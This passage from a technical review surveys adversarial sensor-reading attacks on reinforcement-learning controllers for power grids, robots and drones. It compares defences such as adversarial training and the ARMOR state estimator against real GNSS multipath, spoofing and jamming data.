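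They also prove that the expected loss is at most γR/(1−γ)·Q_max·√(2B), where B is the average KL divergence between the policy's responses to true and false readings, and Q_max is the largest possible magnitude of an action value. At γ = 0.99 and R = 0.35, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss, 2Q_max, when B is above 0.0017.

### Voltage readings in a power network

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) studied a controller that must keep voltages within 5% of their nominal value on the IEEE 123-bus network, a standard test case (a bus is a connection point). The controller is a double DQN, a DQN variant less prone to overestimating action values. Once an hour it sets inverters, capacitors, voltage regulators and batteries, and its reward penalises voltage deviations, power losses and equipment switching.

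The adversary can change every voltage reading by up to 0.1, or 10% of the nominal voltage. Chung and Zhang attacked three controllers with FGSM and with 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). Two of the controllers had trained on such attacks, which began after 1,000 of the 9,000 training episodes and then occurred with a probability of one half. The table gives the mean reward per simulated day and the number of voltage violations in 50 days:

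| Training | Reward, no attack | Reward, FGSM | Reward, PGD | Violations, FGSM | Violations, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| With FGSM | −6.88 | −9.43 | −10.35 | 0 | 257 |
| With PGD | −6.73 | −9.16 | −8.49 | 0 | 0 |

FGSM reduced the ordinary controller's reward more, but PGD caused many more violations, so reward alone is a poor measure of danger here. PGD also pushed only 44% of the readings to their limit, compared with 92% for FGSM, so it probably used less energy.

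Adversarial training slightly improved the reward without an attack. Its visible drawback was wear on the equipment from switching. Under an FGSM attack, the PGD-trained controller switched 8.7 times an hour, compared with 7.6 for the FGSM-trained one.

The zero violations in the last row are weaker evidence than they look, because Chung and Zhang did not test any learned adversary. Their training rule also scores a false reading as if the network were really in the state the reading shows, the same mistake that Zhang and colleagues corrected in the critic attack. The learned action values therefore do not estimate the reward under attack.

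### Attacks built from recordings

The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* has 20 recordings of safe runs and a simulator of the same task, but it has no access to the policy's weights and never queries the policy. It uses the recordings and simulator to learn which states are probably unsafe and to train a substitute policy and a model of the motion. It then computes perturbations on these substitutes.

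The main targets were PPO policies trained to keep a safety cost below a limit. For the cars and drones in the table, the cost is the number of unsafe steps in a run of at most 300. For road driving, it is the number of steps above the speed limit in a run of at most 1,001. The amplitude bound ε applies to every raw reading.

| Task | ε | Cost, no attack | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 0.20 | 1.1 | 124.8 |
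| Car, run | 0.20 | 0.1 | 256.6 |
| Drone, circle | 0.05 | 0.2 | 54.8 |
| Drone, run | 0.20 | 0.0 | 256.1 |
| Road driving | 0.007 | 0.01 | 11.9 |

In the road task, the reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. Recordings of a different safe controller worked about as well as recordings of the target, so keeping the target's recordings secret is not enough to prevent the attack. The attack was less reliable under tight limits, and it failed to beat random noise in three of the 15 combinations of task and limit.

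Adversarial training gave inconsistent protection at ε = 0.10. It lowered the circling car's cost from 96.8 to between 65 and 72, but raised the running drone's from 65.6 to between 108 and 259. The best version of the state-adversarial smoothness penalty cut the cost to 0.8 for the car and zero for the drone, but the drone's reward without an attack fell from 1,137 to 553.

A wider safety margin also helped. Cars trained with another algorithm drove more slowly in the run task and earned 7% to 15% less reward. They had no violations up to ε = 0.10, and at ε = 0.20 their cost was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the faster car.

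The researchers also attacked a real wheeled robot on an indoor track. Its policy reads 128 numbers that summarise the camera image, plus the forward speed and turning rate. With errors of up to 0.1 in each number, the robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs, compared with none of 20 without an attack. At a limit of 0.2, an attack that used the policy's own gradients drove it off the track in all nine runs, while random noise of the same energy never did. These attacks changed the numbers inside the computer, so they do not show that anyone could produce the same errors by interfering with the camera.

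### Estimating the state behind false readings

Instead of making the policy less sensitive, a designer can try to remove the error before the policy acts. Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *ARMOR*, do this for a simulated drone with four rotors:

1. During training, a "teacher" network receives the sensor readings together with the facts of the attack, including which sensor is wrong and by how much. It compresses them into a short description of the drone's state and its uncertainty.
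2. PPO trains the policy on this description instead of the raw readings.
3. A "student" network with memory learns to produce the same description from the last 200 readings alone.
4. In flight, the policy uses the student's description.

The table compares ARMOR with a policy trained alongside an adversary. A flight counts as successful if it ends within 5 m of its goal.

| Sensor | Error | Longest attack | Success, adversarial training | Success, ARMOR |
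|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | drift, 1–20 m | 60 s | 82% | 87% |
| Gyroscope | oscillation, 1–90° | 60 s | 78% | 83% |
| Accelerometer | oscillation, 0.5–1 m/s² | 30 s | 80% | 83% |
| Magnetometer | random, 10–90° | 60 s | 92% | 94% |
| Optical flow (sideways motion) | random, 0.1–0.5 m/s | 30 s | 83% | 90% |

An undefended policy crashed in every run under the GPS and gyroscope attacks, while neither defended policy crashed in these tests. ARMOR reached about the same training reward in half as many steps and lost no reward when it was not under attack.

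ARMOR's advantage was larger against errors that were not in its training. After training only on GPS errors, it succeeded in 60% of flights with a faulty gyroscope, whereas the adversarially trained policy always failed. When the accelerometer was also faulty, ARMOR succeeded in 50% of flights and crashed in 10%.

ARMOR succeeded in 81% of flights when GPS errors grew slowly, compared with 63% for adversarial training. Memory probably helps because the student can compare the reported position with earlier speeds and angles. But a constant position error present from the start may leave nothing to compare, as with the cart. Dash and colleagues used preset error patterns, so their tests don't cover an attacker who searches for errors that the student fails to remove.

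### How the limits compare

All five studies bound amplitude. The last column gives an energy limit large enough to permit the same attacks:

| System | Limit on timing | Equivalent energy limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wind farm | error changes by at most a tenth of its limit per step | ‖ξ‖₂ ≤ 1.24, with readings scaled from −1 to 1 |
| Aircraft separation | false with probability R at each step | ‖ξ‖₂ ≤ 4.9, with each error divided by its own limit |
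| Power network | none | ‖ξ‖₂ ≤ 1.11, for one reading per bus |
| Wheeled robot, ε = 0.1 | none | ‖ξ‖₂ ≤ 1.14 |
| ARMOR, GPS only | at most 60 seconds | time integral of ‖ξ‖₂² ≤ 24,000 m²·s |

The aircraft figure covers six aircraft with four altered readings each. The limit for the simulated cars and drones is again ε√n. ARMOR's limits are the closest to an episode energy budget because they cap both the size and the duration of an attack.

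These conversions hold for the damage done to undefended policies, but results for defended policies convert much less well, especially when the test limited how fast the error could change. On the wind farm, the error in wind direction can change by only 1° per step, or 0.0056 in scaled units. An energy-limited adversary can switch from +α to −α in one step, so it stays within the wind farm's limits only if α is at most 0.0028. The 7.9% gain therefore provides almost no evidence about larger energy limits.

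Constraining the adversary's network can also make its errors smoother. *Keep on Going* (2025) trains a walking humanoid robot against an adversary that alters its terrain map, among other inputs. The training penalises large weights in the adversary's network, so similar situations lead to similar errors. This penalty doesn't set a fixed rate limit that one could convert.

### Real faults and interference

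Satellite receivers provide some of the best data on real sensor errors. Peretic, Gilabert and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Analysis of GNSS Multipath Errors in Urban Canyons*, drove a receiver through Columbus, Ohio, and measured the errors in its distance readings to individual satellites. When a satellite was in view, the errors were roughly Gaussian and centred on zero, so an energy limit suits them. When buildings blocked the view, the errors became biased and large ones became more common.

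*Empirical Analysis of Multipath and Non-Line-of-Sight Errors on Receiver Measurements* (Peretic, Christie and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Boston. For blocked satellites, one receiver had a mean error of 53.2 m, and about 15% of its errors exceeded 125 m. For another receiver on the same antenna, the figures were 22.7 m and about 8%. A ball centred on zero describes such errors poorly, because a ball large enough to include the bias also permits equally large errors in the opposite direction.

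A receiver combines several distances into one position, and the Columbus study puts the resulting position errors at about the width of the streets there, roughly 27 m. The 60 m limit in the aircraft study is therefore realistic or even generous. The timing is less realistic, because a false position that jumps 60 m in one second implies a speed of about 60 m/s. The drones cannot fly faster than 36 m/s, so a simple check could reject many of the false readings.

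Deliberate spoofing, which replaces satellite signals with false ones, can avoid such jumps by shifting the reported position gradually. A drift of 1 m/s produces a 60 m error in a minute. Zongo and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this kind of attack, and they expect their policy's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent. The rate limit in the wind farm test and the slow GPS errors in ARMOR are closer to gradual spoofing.

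Spoofing also affects several instruments at once. According to a working-group report quoted in Aviation Week's *Spoofing*, the false signal typically changes the position, altitude, date and time. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) adds that aircraft can feed the false position into their inertial navigation, which then accumulates errors. ICAO (2026), the United Nations aviation agency, presented an analysis of lasting navigation problems on 397 transatlantic flights first spoofed over the Black Sea. Most of ARMOR's tests corrupt one sensor for a minute, so they don't capture these effects.

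In a power network, an attacker may control only some of the meters, and the false readings must agree with the physics of the grid to escape detection. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) models both restrictions, with between 10% and 100% of the sensors compromised. The voltage-control study models neither, so its adversary can alter every voltage reading independently. This makes the adversary stronger than most real attackers but perhaps also easier to detect.

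Jamming fits none of these limits. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, describes it in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026) as interference that reduces or removes navigation capability. A policy may then receive no position at all, and its response depends on what the software substitutes for the missing reading. Field data are scarce because transmitting such interference is generally illegal. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) provides recordings from Jammertest 2024, a Norwegian event where it is permitted. Engineers could replay such recordings to a policy instead of choosing a limit by hand.
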